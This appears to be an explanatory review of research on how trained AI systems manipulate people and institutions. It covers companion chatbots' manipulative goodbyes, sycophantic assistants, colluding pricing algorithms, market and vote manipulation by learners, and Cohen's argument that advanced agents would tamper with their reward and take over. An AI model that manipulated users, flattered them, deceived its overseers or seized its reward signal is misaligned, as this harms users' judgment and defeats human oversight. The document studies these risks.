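A chatbot's reply to a goodbye is one place to look for pressure, because the user has just made their wishes clear. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular companion apps this way. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot, and then said goodbye. The researchers did this 200 times per app, and two of them classified the chatbots' replies to the goodbye.

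On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. In some replies, the character complained that the user was leaving too soon or said it needed them. In others, it physically stopped the user from going. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies. It is designed for wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation.

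De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4, then said goodbye. The researchers randomly chose how the companion would reply, and people could then leave or keep talking for up to 10 minutes.

| Reply to the farewell | Average seconds spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards |
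|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in the story) | 63 | 1.6 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 42 | 0.9 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger led people to send more messages. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message, and in 75% the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, even when the chatbot had just written that it was grabbing their arm. In a second experiment, the hint worked equally well after five and 15 minutes of conversation, so its effect didn't depend on a long relationship.

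In another experiment, people read one of these exchanges and said how they would react as users. Begging and physical restraint made them more inclined to quit the app, but the hint did not. Judging by what people said they would do, a company that used the hint would gain the most extra conversation without obviously losing customers.

This is fairly good evidence of undue influence, although the effect lasted only a minute or two and the researchers had told people to say goodbye. The tactics exploited curiosity or politeness to keep people in conversations that many of them were trying to end. However, the study didn't examine whether training caused the apps to use these tactics. The text that language models learn from includes plenty of fiction about possessive lovers, and a character who grabs someone's arm sounds like role-play. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular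 characters chosen at random, and those characters' descriptions may have encouraged clinginess.

Chai's low rate also counts somewhat against engagement training as the main explanation. Chai had published a method for optimising conversation length, but its app used these tactics less than the other four. But the company may have changed its method between 2023 and 2025, and the apps differ in many other ways. To identify the cause, a company would need to compare the same character, with the same prompt, before and after training for engagement.

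### Do users like the conversations that mislead them?

The farewell tests used scripted situations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer service of Anthropic, an AI company where some of the researchers work. They looked for conversations that could lead a person to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. To protect privacy, they used language models to classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

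A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, more than any other severe risk. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of them daily. Moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. False beliefs usually came from sycophantic agreement, and less often from outright fabrication. For example, Claude confirmed some users' claims that family members or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. These users typically asked for confirmation and then built on it.

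Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, a person appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on one by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, a person had taken an action that conflicted with their values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers think these figures are probably too low, because people may never return to report a regret. But classification errors could make them too high, since wrongly flagging one conversation in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05%.

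A separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations matters more for the theory of feedback gaming. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which a person had apparently adopted a distorted belief. But conversations in which a person had acted against their values received a lower share, probably because many of those people already regretted what they had done. A thumbs-up therefore seems to be a particularly poor guide when the user hasn't noticed the harm.

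These ratings don't show that the risky replies caused the approval. People choose whether to rate a conversation, each rating covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. The share of risky conversations in this sample rose during 2025, especially from around June, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the increase was gradual, and users' willingness to discuss personal problems may have changed, so the researchers don't attribute the rise to any model.

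They tested more directly whether Anthropic's reward would encourage such replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite them, sampled 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons) to pick the best. The preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing from more candidates didn't substantially change the share of disempowering answers. This is some evidence against reward training as the cause of Claude's behaviour, although the prompts were artificial. It also means that the preference model didn't reliably discourage such answers. A reward based directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have favoured them.

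### What sycophantic advice does to judgment

Researchers need to randomly assign people to sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots to find out whether sycophancy itself changes people's judgment. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 commercial and open-weight models 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Zhang and colleagues had used. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

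In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each described a conflict from their own lives to a chatbot and discussed it over eight turns. A sycophantic version of the chatbot endorsed their behaviour about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other version tended to disapprove. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

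The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in someone else's dilemma and read a single reply. Cheng and colleagues also found that about 75% of people who had received a non-sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault when writing to the other person in the conflict, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one. People trusted a reply less when the researchers told them it came from an AI rather than a human, but it influenced their judgment about as much.

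The main limitation is that the experiments had no neutral condition. The researchers had tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as agreement. Part of the gap may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves rather than the sycophantic one making them more confident. In the live conversations, the researchers also had only one side of each story, so some participants may have been right not to change their minds. The case for undue influence is stronger in the imagined dilemmas, where the forum had agreed that the person was at fault.

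In the live experiment, people rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. A reward based on users' opinions would therefore favour sycophancy, which fits OpenAI's explanation that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. These experiments can't show that reward training causes sycophancy, because the researchers deliberately made one chatbot sycophantic.

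### How developers use feedback after GPT-4o

OpenAI's second account describes thumbs ratings as often useful, and the company didn't promise to stop using them. In May 2025 it committed to testing for sycophancy before each release, and to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality even if the A/B test results looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. These safeguards mostly add checks on the trained model, and their value depends on whether the company acts on a warning when users seem happy.

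At Meta, Han and colleagues limited reward hacking by testing different weights on hearts and choosing a moderate one. They also suggested rewarding hearts only when a reply already scores well on helpfulness, which would allow a goodbye at the natural end of a conversation but not in the middle. In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues wrote that human feedback still plays a central role in training AI assistants, alongside synthetic data based on written principles. Human feedback includes annotators' ratings, so we can't tell from this how much any particular company relies on feedback from its users.

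OpenAI also said it was revising how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, and Han and colleagues hope to optimise for retention and trust. A reward based on these measures could reflect people's regret at sending a message that Claude drafted, but not harm that they never notice. Someone who still believes that Claude uncovered a conspiracy against them may be satisfied for months, and would count as a retained user.

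## Can learners manipulate markets, elections and other institutions?

Chatbots trained on ratings earn reward from what people think of their replies. Other learners earn it from institutions, which turn inputs into decisions. A market turns sellers' prices into sales, a tax office turns incomes into bills, and an election turns ballots into a winner. If a learner's reward depends on the decision and its actions affect the inputs, it may gain by distorting them. Everitt and Hutter traced the same causal path through a person's feedback, but here an institution's rule replaces the person's judgment.

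A rule applies the same way each time, so a trick that works once may keep working, and a learner can practise it in simulation. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulated markets, economies and elections with simple rules, where researchers can calculate what honest participants would have earned.

The meaning of manipulation is less clear for institutions than for people, because an institution has no beliefs or preferences of its own. We can still ask whether the influence exploits a weakness in the institution's rules, and whether the people who rely on the institution would endorse it. For example, a shop that wins customers by lowering its prices affects the market in the way that people who rely on the market want.

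### Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

Competition keeps prices down because a firm that undercuts its rivals gains customers. Firms can avoid competing on price by agreeing to keep prices high, but competition law forbids such agreements. The law is more lenient toward tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement, partly because regulators think people find it extremely difficult.

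Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether RL algorithms could learn to collude. The algorithms set prices for two simulated firms that sold similar products. In each period, they simultaneously chose from 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above what a monopolist would charge. They could remember only the previous period's prices, couldn't communicate, and started with no knowledge of the market.

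Both firms used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging price a after the pair of prices s. After each period, the algorithm updates the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit it has just earned, s′ is the new pair of prices, and α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The discount factor δ was 0.95. The algorithms began by pricing at random and gradually shifted to whichever price had the highest estimate.

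Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

Δ = (π̄ − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

π̄ is the average profit per firm after learning, π_N is the profit under competition, and π_M is the profit if the firms priced as a single monopolist. Across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration rates, Δ ranged from about 0.70 to 0.90.

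High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the algorithms may have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. In an earlier simulation by other researchers, algorithms that couldn't punish rivals, because they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits, restricted their output even more than far-sighted ones.

To test whether the algorithms punished price cuts, Calvano and colleagues forced one to cut its price for a single period, then let both continue with the strategies they had learned. If both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. In most cases prices returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The price war cost the firm that started it 3–4% of its discounted profits, and more than 95% of such price cuts were unprofitable.

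The return to high prices matters as much as the punishment, because each algorithm sometimes cuts its price at random while it is still exploring. If the response were a permanent price war, one random cut would keep both firms at low prices until further exploration got them out. The algorithms learned strategies that return to high prices after such a cut. Unlike the LOLA agents in an earlier section, neither algorithm models how its opponent learns, but each one's retaliation still makes undercutting less profitable for the other.

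Collusion also depended on how heavily the algorithms weighted future profit. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, Δ fell from above 0.80 to 0.16, and rounding prices to the 15 available values could account for up to 0.12 of the remaining 0.16. Algorithms with no memory of past prices also earned little more than the competitive profit.

The most practical objection is that the algorithms learn slowly. At one typical setting they took 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if each period lasted five minutes. Profits started rising much earlier, and a firm could train its algorithm in a simulation before using it. But most of what the algorithms learned was specific to the rival they trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new rivals, Δ dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training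 time.

The simulated market was also simple. Both firms used the same kind of algorithm, and neither had private cost changes that could make a harmless price cut look like cheating. Δ fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. When one firm entered and left at random, Δ fell below 0.60 and undercutting was often profitable. Collusion weakened in these tests but did not disappear. However, the researchers tested each complication separately, and a real market would have several at once.

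Language models may not need such long training. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that language models setting prices in a simulated market quickly reached prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. Since these models hadn't been trained by RL on that market, the result is better evidence of what they had already learned than of what a reward for profit would teach them.

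### Evidence from petrol stations and rents

German petrol stations provide some of the best field evidence. In a 2024 study, Stephanie Assad and co-authors compared stations before and after they seemed to adopt pricing software. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. This suggests that the software weakened competition, since a tool that merely predicted demand better should also have helped a station that adopted it alone. But the researchers inferred which stations used the software from sudden changes in their pricing. They couldn't inspect the software, so they couldn't establish that it learned by reinforcement or punished price cuts.

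Rent-setting software is weaker evidence for learned collusion. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that competing landlords supplied the software with private data about their leases. Landlords could coordinate through shared data even if the software followed fixed formulas, so the allegation doesn't depend on the software learning anything.

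Calvano and colleagues note that firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works. Outsiders may be able to show that prices rose after firms adopted it, but they need access to the algorithm to find out why.

### Losing on trades to move a benchmark

A pricing algorithm profits in the same market it distorts, but a trader can also lose money in one market to make more in another. Financial benchmarks, published estimates of a price or interest rate, create this opportunity because they determine the payments on many contracts. Duffie and Dworczak (2014), in *Robust Benchmark Design*, point out that the data behind a benchmark come from reports or trades by parties whose profits depend on the result. The contracts tied to a benchmark are often worth far more than the trades used to calculate it, so a fairly small trade can shift large payments. The best-known manipulation scandal involved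 LIBOR, a benchmark for the interest rates at which banks lend to one another.

Suppose an asset is worth $100, and the benchmark is its average price during a short window. A trader holds a contract that pays her the difference between the benchmark and $100 on each of 10,000 units. If she buys q units during the window, she raises both the benchmark and the price she pays by $0.001q. Afterwards the price recovers and she sells at $100. She loses 0.001q² dollars on the trades and gains 0.001q × 10,000 dollars on the contract, so her net gain is

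0.001q (10,000 − q)

| Units bought | Benchmark | Loss on trades | Gain on contract | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.00 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 500 | $100.50 | $250 | $5,000 | $4,750 |
| 5,000 | $105.00 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| 10,000 | $110.00 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |

Whoever holds the other side of the contract pays for her gain. A learner rewarded for her total profit could find this strategy gradually, because buying even a few units is profitable and each further increase adds to the profit. The recommender in the earlier example could not learn its strategy this way, since showing Bob conspiracy content once or twice only reduced its reward. A learner rewarded for the trades alone would buy nothing, so the incentive exists only if the designer includes the contract in the reward.

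*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulated a market with one such manipulator. The other traders followed "zero-intelligence" strategies, which are simple rules with no strategic reasoning. The manipulator used either a strategy of this kind or one learned by deep RL (RL with neural networks). Manipulation reduced its profit in the market, but its gain from the benchmark exceeded the profit it lost.

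The traders as a group also gained less from the market itself. But their total gain rose when the researchers included the manipulator's profit from the benchmark, so a regulator who looked only at that total might think manipulation was beneficial. The total leaves out the losses that would normally fall on people outside the market who hold the opposite side of the manipulator's contracts. It is harder to say how the strategy would do against real traders, who might notice that the price is temporarily too high and sell.

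### Can a trading agent discover manipulation through the noise?

A trader may be able to manipulate a price profitably without an outside contract. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studied a simulated market where a trade's lasting effect on the price isn't proportional to the trade's size.

For example, suppose that buying one share always raises the price by $1, but selling four at once lowers it by only $2. Each order trades halfway between the price before it and the price after it. If the price starts at $100, a trader who buys four shares one at a time pays $100.50, $101.50, $102.50 and $103.50, or $408. The price is now $104. Selling all four at once brings in $103 each, or $412, for a profit of $4 before other trading costs. If the sale had lowered the price by $4, in proportion to its size, the profit would have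 been zero.

Tsaknaki and colleagues first showed that profitable manipulation was possible in their market. They then gave two methods the same amount of simulated trading data. One used the correct equations for how trades affect prices and only had to estimate their parameters. The other was an RL agent that worked without equations. When prices were moderately volatile, the RL agent found profitable manipulative strategies and did better than the equation-based method, whose parameter estimates contained errors. The equation-based method did better when volatility was low, and neither method found a way to manipulate the price when volatility was high.

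In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive was present but high volatility kept it hidden. This is only limited reassurance, because markets have calmer periods and a firm with more data could detect smaller effects.

Spoofing is closer to ordinary deception. A spoofer places orders that it plans to cancel, so that other traders see demand or supply that isn't there. In the talk *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?*, Cartea (2023) described a simple model of an exchange's order book and derived conditions under which a learning algorithm will learn to spoof. Data from the Nasdaq stock exchange indicated that conditions there favour learning to spoof. This is evidence that the incentive exists in a real market, though not that any deployed algorithm has acted on it.

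### Avoiding a tax that is also learning

A government can respond to manipulation by changing its policy, whereas markets have few rules that anyone can quickly change. *The AI Economist* (2021) simulated this kind of response with RL on both sides. Workers learned to maximise their own welfare after tax, while a planner learned a tax schedule to maximise the whole society's welfare. The workers first adapted to random tax rates, and then the planner and the workers learned together.

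In a simple one-step economy, the planner learned the schedule that economic theory recommends. In a more complex one, workers specialised as gatherers or builders according to their skills. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that highly skilled workers also learned to avoid tax by changing when they earned income.

Workers can reduce their tax bills by changing when they earn their income. Suppose the rate is 10% on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 40% on anything above that. A worker who earns 200 coins in one year and none in the next owes 10 + 40 = 50 coins. If the same worker earned 100 coins in each year, they would owe only 20 in total. Society produces the same amount in both cases, but the government has 30 fewer coins to redistribute in the second.

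Moving income between years is often legal, and many people would call it planning, not manipulation. It may be more accurate to say that the workers exploited a weakness in a rule that taxes each year separately. Despite the gaming, the planner improved social welfare compared with the alternatives that *The AI Economist* tested. Adapting to the workers may have let it find taxes that held up reasonably well under avoidance.

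The planner's success depended on how welfare was defined and on the list of actions available to the workers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the comparison assumes people have no responses outside that list. Real taxpayers might move abroad, hide income or lobby for an exemption, and a tax schedule designed for the simulation could work badly if they did.

### How much a voter needs to know

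A voter can manipulate an election by submitting a false ranking of the candidates. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extensions show that every reasonable voting method based on rankings sometimes rewards this. They don't show how often the opportunity arises or how hard it is to recognise.

A committee of five uses the Borda method to choose among four candidates. A first place earns three points, a second place two, a third place one and a last place none. Three members rank the candidates B, A, C, D, and a fourth ranks them A, B, D, C. The fifth member's true ranking is A, B, C, D.

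| Fifth member's ballot | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: A, B, C, D | 12 | 13 | 4 | 1 | B |
| False: A, C, D, B | 12 | 11 | 5 | 2 | A |

The fifth member defeats the first choice of a majority by pretending to think B is the worst candidate. To do this, the member needs some idea of how the others will vote.

In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) asked how much a learner needs to know to manipulate a vote. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to vote in simulated committees with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received one voter's preferences and partial information about the others, such as how many voters ranked each candidate first, and then submitted a ranking, which could be the honest one. They compared eight voting methods and measured how hard each was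 to manipulate by how large a network had to be to gain from a dishonest ranking.

The Borda method was highly manipulable even with limited information. Instant Runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, was not highly manipulable with limited information, although an ideal voter with full information could gain quite a lot by manipulating it. One likely reason is that placing B last has no effect in Instant Runoff while A is still in the race. The voter would have to rank someone other than A first, and whether this helps depends on the order in which candidates are eliminated. Two methods based on head-to-head majorities, Minimax and Split Cycle, were the least manipulable overall.

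The researchers trained these networks by supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. For each simulated election, they calculated which rankings would have served the voter best, then trained the network to pick one of them. The experiment therefore measures how easily a network can represent profitable manipulation, whereas an RL agent would also have to find it by trial and error. The experiment also covers only small committees. In an election with thousands of voters, one false ballot almost never changes the result, so a manipulator would do better to influence other people's votes.

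### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

Earlier experiments measured how much language models could change real people's opinions. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied how training a model to win over an audience affects its honesty. They trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories.

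GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages, and each character gave its thoughts and picked one. One method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate the message that most characters preferred. A second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict the characters' thoughts. Neither is RL in the strict sense, since both train the model to imitate selected text, but the selection still rewards messages that win over the audience.

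El and Zou then had simulated audiences compare the trained models with the originals, and used GPT-4o to check for false or misleading content. The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of the comparisons.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate, in points | Messages with false or misleading content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
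| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing, it changed "at least 78" deaths to 80. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful. Both models also used more populist rhetoric and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often.

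The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look larger than these figures do. It reports a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a relative increase based on the share of Llama's pitches that were misleading, which rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. If the model wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, that is about three more misleading pitches, which could be due to chance. The abstract pairs this rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from rejection fine-tuning, under which misleading pitches rose by only 5.7% in relative terms. Its election figures similarly combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

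The evidence is stronger for Qwen on social media, where the same calculation gives an increase from about 17 false posts to 49. Llama's false posts became less common, so training for engagement doesn't always make a model less truthful. But across both models and all the measures of harm, nine of the ten results showed more harm after training, which would be surprising if the training had no effect.

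Falsehoods probably didn't produce most of the gains. Llama won 5.9 points more sales comparisons, but the share of misleading pitches rose by only 0.3 points, so nearly all of its extra wins must have had another cause. El and Zou also asked people to choose between pitches from the original and trained versions of Llama, and they chose the trained version's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). Training on simulated buyers can therefore produce pitches that appeal to real people, but this result doesn't show that the false claims made them appealing. As in the political persuasion experiments, the falsehoods look more like a by-product of training that didn't reward accuracy than the source of the gains.

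El and Zou warn of a race to the bottom, in which each company accepts less honesty to keep up with its competitors. Their training didn't include such a race, because both messages in each comparison came from the same model and no rival responded to that model's success. To test for one, researchers would have to train competing models against each other over many rounds and see whether false claims keep increasing or buyers who discover them switch to another seller.

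## Would more capable learners manipulate their overseers?

According to Everitt and Hutter, a learner only has an incentive to influence things it can affect, and a more capable learner can affect more. A chatbot that can't fool an expert loses no reward by being honest with one, but a more capable chatbot might. Learners could eventually become able to control the people who supervise them. Whether a learner would use that ability depends on what training has led it to pursue, and researchers disagree sharply about this.

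### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes the most explicit argument that more capable learners would manipulate their overseers. Its central thought experiment removes the problem of flawed ratings by supposing that a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number from the camera's image and gives it to an agent as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the real world, so it has to learn from experience how its actions affect its reward.

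Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen so far. Reward equals the number on the box under the "distal" model, and the number the camera records under the "proximal" model. The two numbers have always matched, so past data can't favour either model. Suppose the agent puts paper with a 1 written on it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.6. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent gets 1, because its reward is whatever the program reads. From then on, the best way to earn reward is to control what the camera records.

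The same ambiguity arises when a supervisor types in a rating. Reward might come from satisfying the supervisor, or from the rating recorded on the computer. An agent that acts on the second hypothesis could tamper with the feedback by deceiving the supervisor, or bypass the supervisor and enter the rating itself.

In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains why he doesn't expect the agent to stop at a piece of paper. People would notice and switch it off, which would end its reward. An agent that plans far ahead would therefore try to make sure nobody could interfere, and Cohen thinks this would require taking over the world. It would keep going even when its reward was almost secure, because it could still use more resources, including some that people need to grow food, to cut the chance of losing that reward from one in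 a million to one in ten million.

### Six assumptions

The conclusion follows only for a "sufficiently advanced" agent that meets six assumptions. Cohen defends each of them in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022). In the essay and the interview, he also describes how most of them could fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human would. | A narrow task may not require any reasoning about where reward comes from. |
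| 2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them. | Designers could make the agent deliberately pessimistic. |
| 3. It has no large initial bias against the proximal model. | For a chess program, "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than any theory involving computers. |
| 4. It can test the two models cheaply. | For a myopic agent, an experiment uses up much of the future that it counts. |
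| 5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it. | Designers could seal the agent and its operator in a box until the episode ends. |
| 6. It can probably beat a less capable agent in any game that is possible to win. | People may never build an agent this capable. |

A calculation with invented numbers shows how assumptions 2 and 4 work together. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step, controlling the camera would earn 1, and the agent gives the proximal model only a 1% chance of being right. An experiment takes one step, so the agent gives up 0.6 to run it. If the agent ignores the danger of being caught, its expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 for each later step, so the experiment is worthwhile only if more than 150 steps remain. An agent that counts five steps of reward would leave the camera alone, while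 one that counts 100,000 would give up 0.6 for an expected gain of about 400.

Assumption 3 seems the most open to doubt. Cohen argues that an agent doing useful work in the real world must already understand cameras and computers, so the proximal model adds little complexity. He also thinks that an agent that dismissed such a reasonable hypothesis would be dogmatic in other ways and therefore less competent. That is plausible for an ideal reasoner, but a trained network's biases depend on its data and training algorithm, and the argument doesn't establish what those biases would be.

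His essay puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 39% or more if AI reaches human level by 2070. He adds up deliberately generous probabilities for each way of avoiding catastrophe and subtracts the sum from 100%. These include 20% for governments enforcing laws against dangerous agents and 10% for every such agent violating at least one assumption. The probabilities are personal judgements, not estimates from data, so the argument for the six assumptions matters more than the 39% figure.

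Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, extend the concern from RL agents to long-term planning agents in general. They argue that tests of sufficiently capable agents are unlikely to reveal these tendencies. An agent that recognised a test would have a reason to behave well, and a test that gave it a real opportunity to escape control would be dangerous to run. They therefore propose that governments forbid developers to build agents this capable and strictly control the resources needed to build them. If they are right about testing, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety, and their prediction is hard to refute by experiment. Sceptics would have to challenge its assumptions instead.

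### Does reward training produce a reward seeker?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues against assuming that a trained agent wants reward. Reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, but this doesn't require the network to represent reward or value it.

Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. Later the robot becomes clever enough to realise that it could press the button itself. Turner questions whether it would, because its training has strengthened tendencies to put rubbish away, and pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing instead. A robot that cared about tidying might even avoid the button so that it would go on caring.

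Turner argues that although training selects for high reward, it need not eventually produce agents that seek reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success, he points out, yet people don't organise their lives around having as many descendants as possible. If the robot earns reward only by putting rubbish away, training selects just as strongly for a robot that wants to put rubbish away. He concedes that reward seeking is possible and expects some agents to value reward weakly. According to a note added in 2023, the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, a family that includes algorithms widely used to train chatbots.

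This argument gives little reason to worry less about the manipulation described in earlier sections. If raters rewarded false confirmations, training could make an assistant give them habitually, even if it had no interest in ratings. But whether an assistant seeks good ratings does affect how far the manipulation would spread. A habit should appear mainly in situations that resemble training, whereas an agent that sought good ratings would look for new ways to get them whenever circumstances changed.

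Cohen replies with a different example, in which an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use its early attempts at each game to find out what earns points, then do more of that. Cohen thinks this amounts to deliberately optimising reward, and that an agent that has learned the strategy in games would consider it elsewhere. His critics had said that a player could start with expectations about what counts as success and update them for each game, but Cohen considers this the same strategy.

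The central question in this exchange is whether assumption 1 holds, and in particular whether the agent has to learn from reward while it works. Cohen's game player sees its score, but a chatbot trained by RLHF usually doesn't see the reward model's score for its replies. The training algorithm uses that score to change the chatbot's weights. An agent that writes a program, runs tests on it and tries again is closer to the game player, because it can learn from the test results what counts as success.

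In the comments on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, raises a different objection. He expects a sophisticated policy that chooses actions for their expected reward to outperform one that tries to complete the task, so training should gradually favour the reward-seeking policy. Steve Byrnes replies that if reward tracks task completion early in training, an agent may come to want to complete the task. By the time it understands its situation, it may deliberately avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

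Lukas Finnveden argues that the disagreement depends on how often reward and the task diverge. Byrnes's account is plausible if they diverge only when the agent seizes control of the reward. It is less plausible if there are always small mismatches, as when an agent trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out what the human will rate highly. The evidence about annotators in an earlier section suggests that such mismatches are common. An agent that predicts its rater's approval already has much of what it needs to mislead the rater, even if it would never seize control of the reward.

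Language models complicate Turner's argument because they are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before RL begins. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't analysed this case. He has since accepted that RL could strengthen thoughts about reward that a model already has, and he considers reward seeking more likely than he did then. He still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce it spontaneously.

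### When tampering doesn't pay

Even an agent that wanted reward might stay honest because tampering is risky. Suppose honest work earns h per step, successful tampering earns the maximum of 1 per step, and failure leads to a shutdown with no further reward. If tampering succeeds with probability p, its expected reward is higher only when p is greater than h. An agent that earns 0.9 honestly would need a better than 90% chance of success.

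This calculation also weakens Cohen's point about an agent with almost perfect security. If honest work already earns 0.999999 per step, a takeover must have less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing to be worth attempting. Cohen can answer that a sufficiently advanced agent could wait until it was that certain. The dispute then depends on a strong version of assumption 6, in which the agent is almost certain to win rather than just likely to.

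Cohen doubts that a long-term planner would tamper on a small scale, because people would notice and turn it off. On his account, an agent that behaves well for a time could be honest or could be waiting to tamper. This reasoning applies only if the agent plans far ahead and its overseers would notice the tampering. When overseers miss small-scale gaming, training can reinforce it even if the agent has no plan.

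Honest work may also earn more reward than manipulation. In Chandna and colleagues' corrected reading experiment, the model had an honest way to improve and learned it in training. The usual reply is that this depends on how hard the work is. As tasks approach the limit of what a model can do, correct answers become harder to produce, and if overseers can't check the work, convincing errors may earn just as much reward. Which side is right therefore depends on whether people's ability to judge work keeps up with the systems that produce it.

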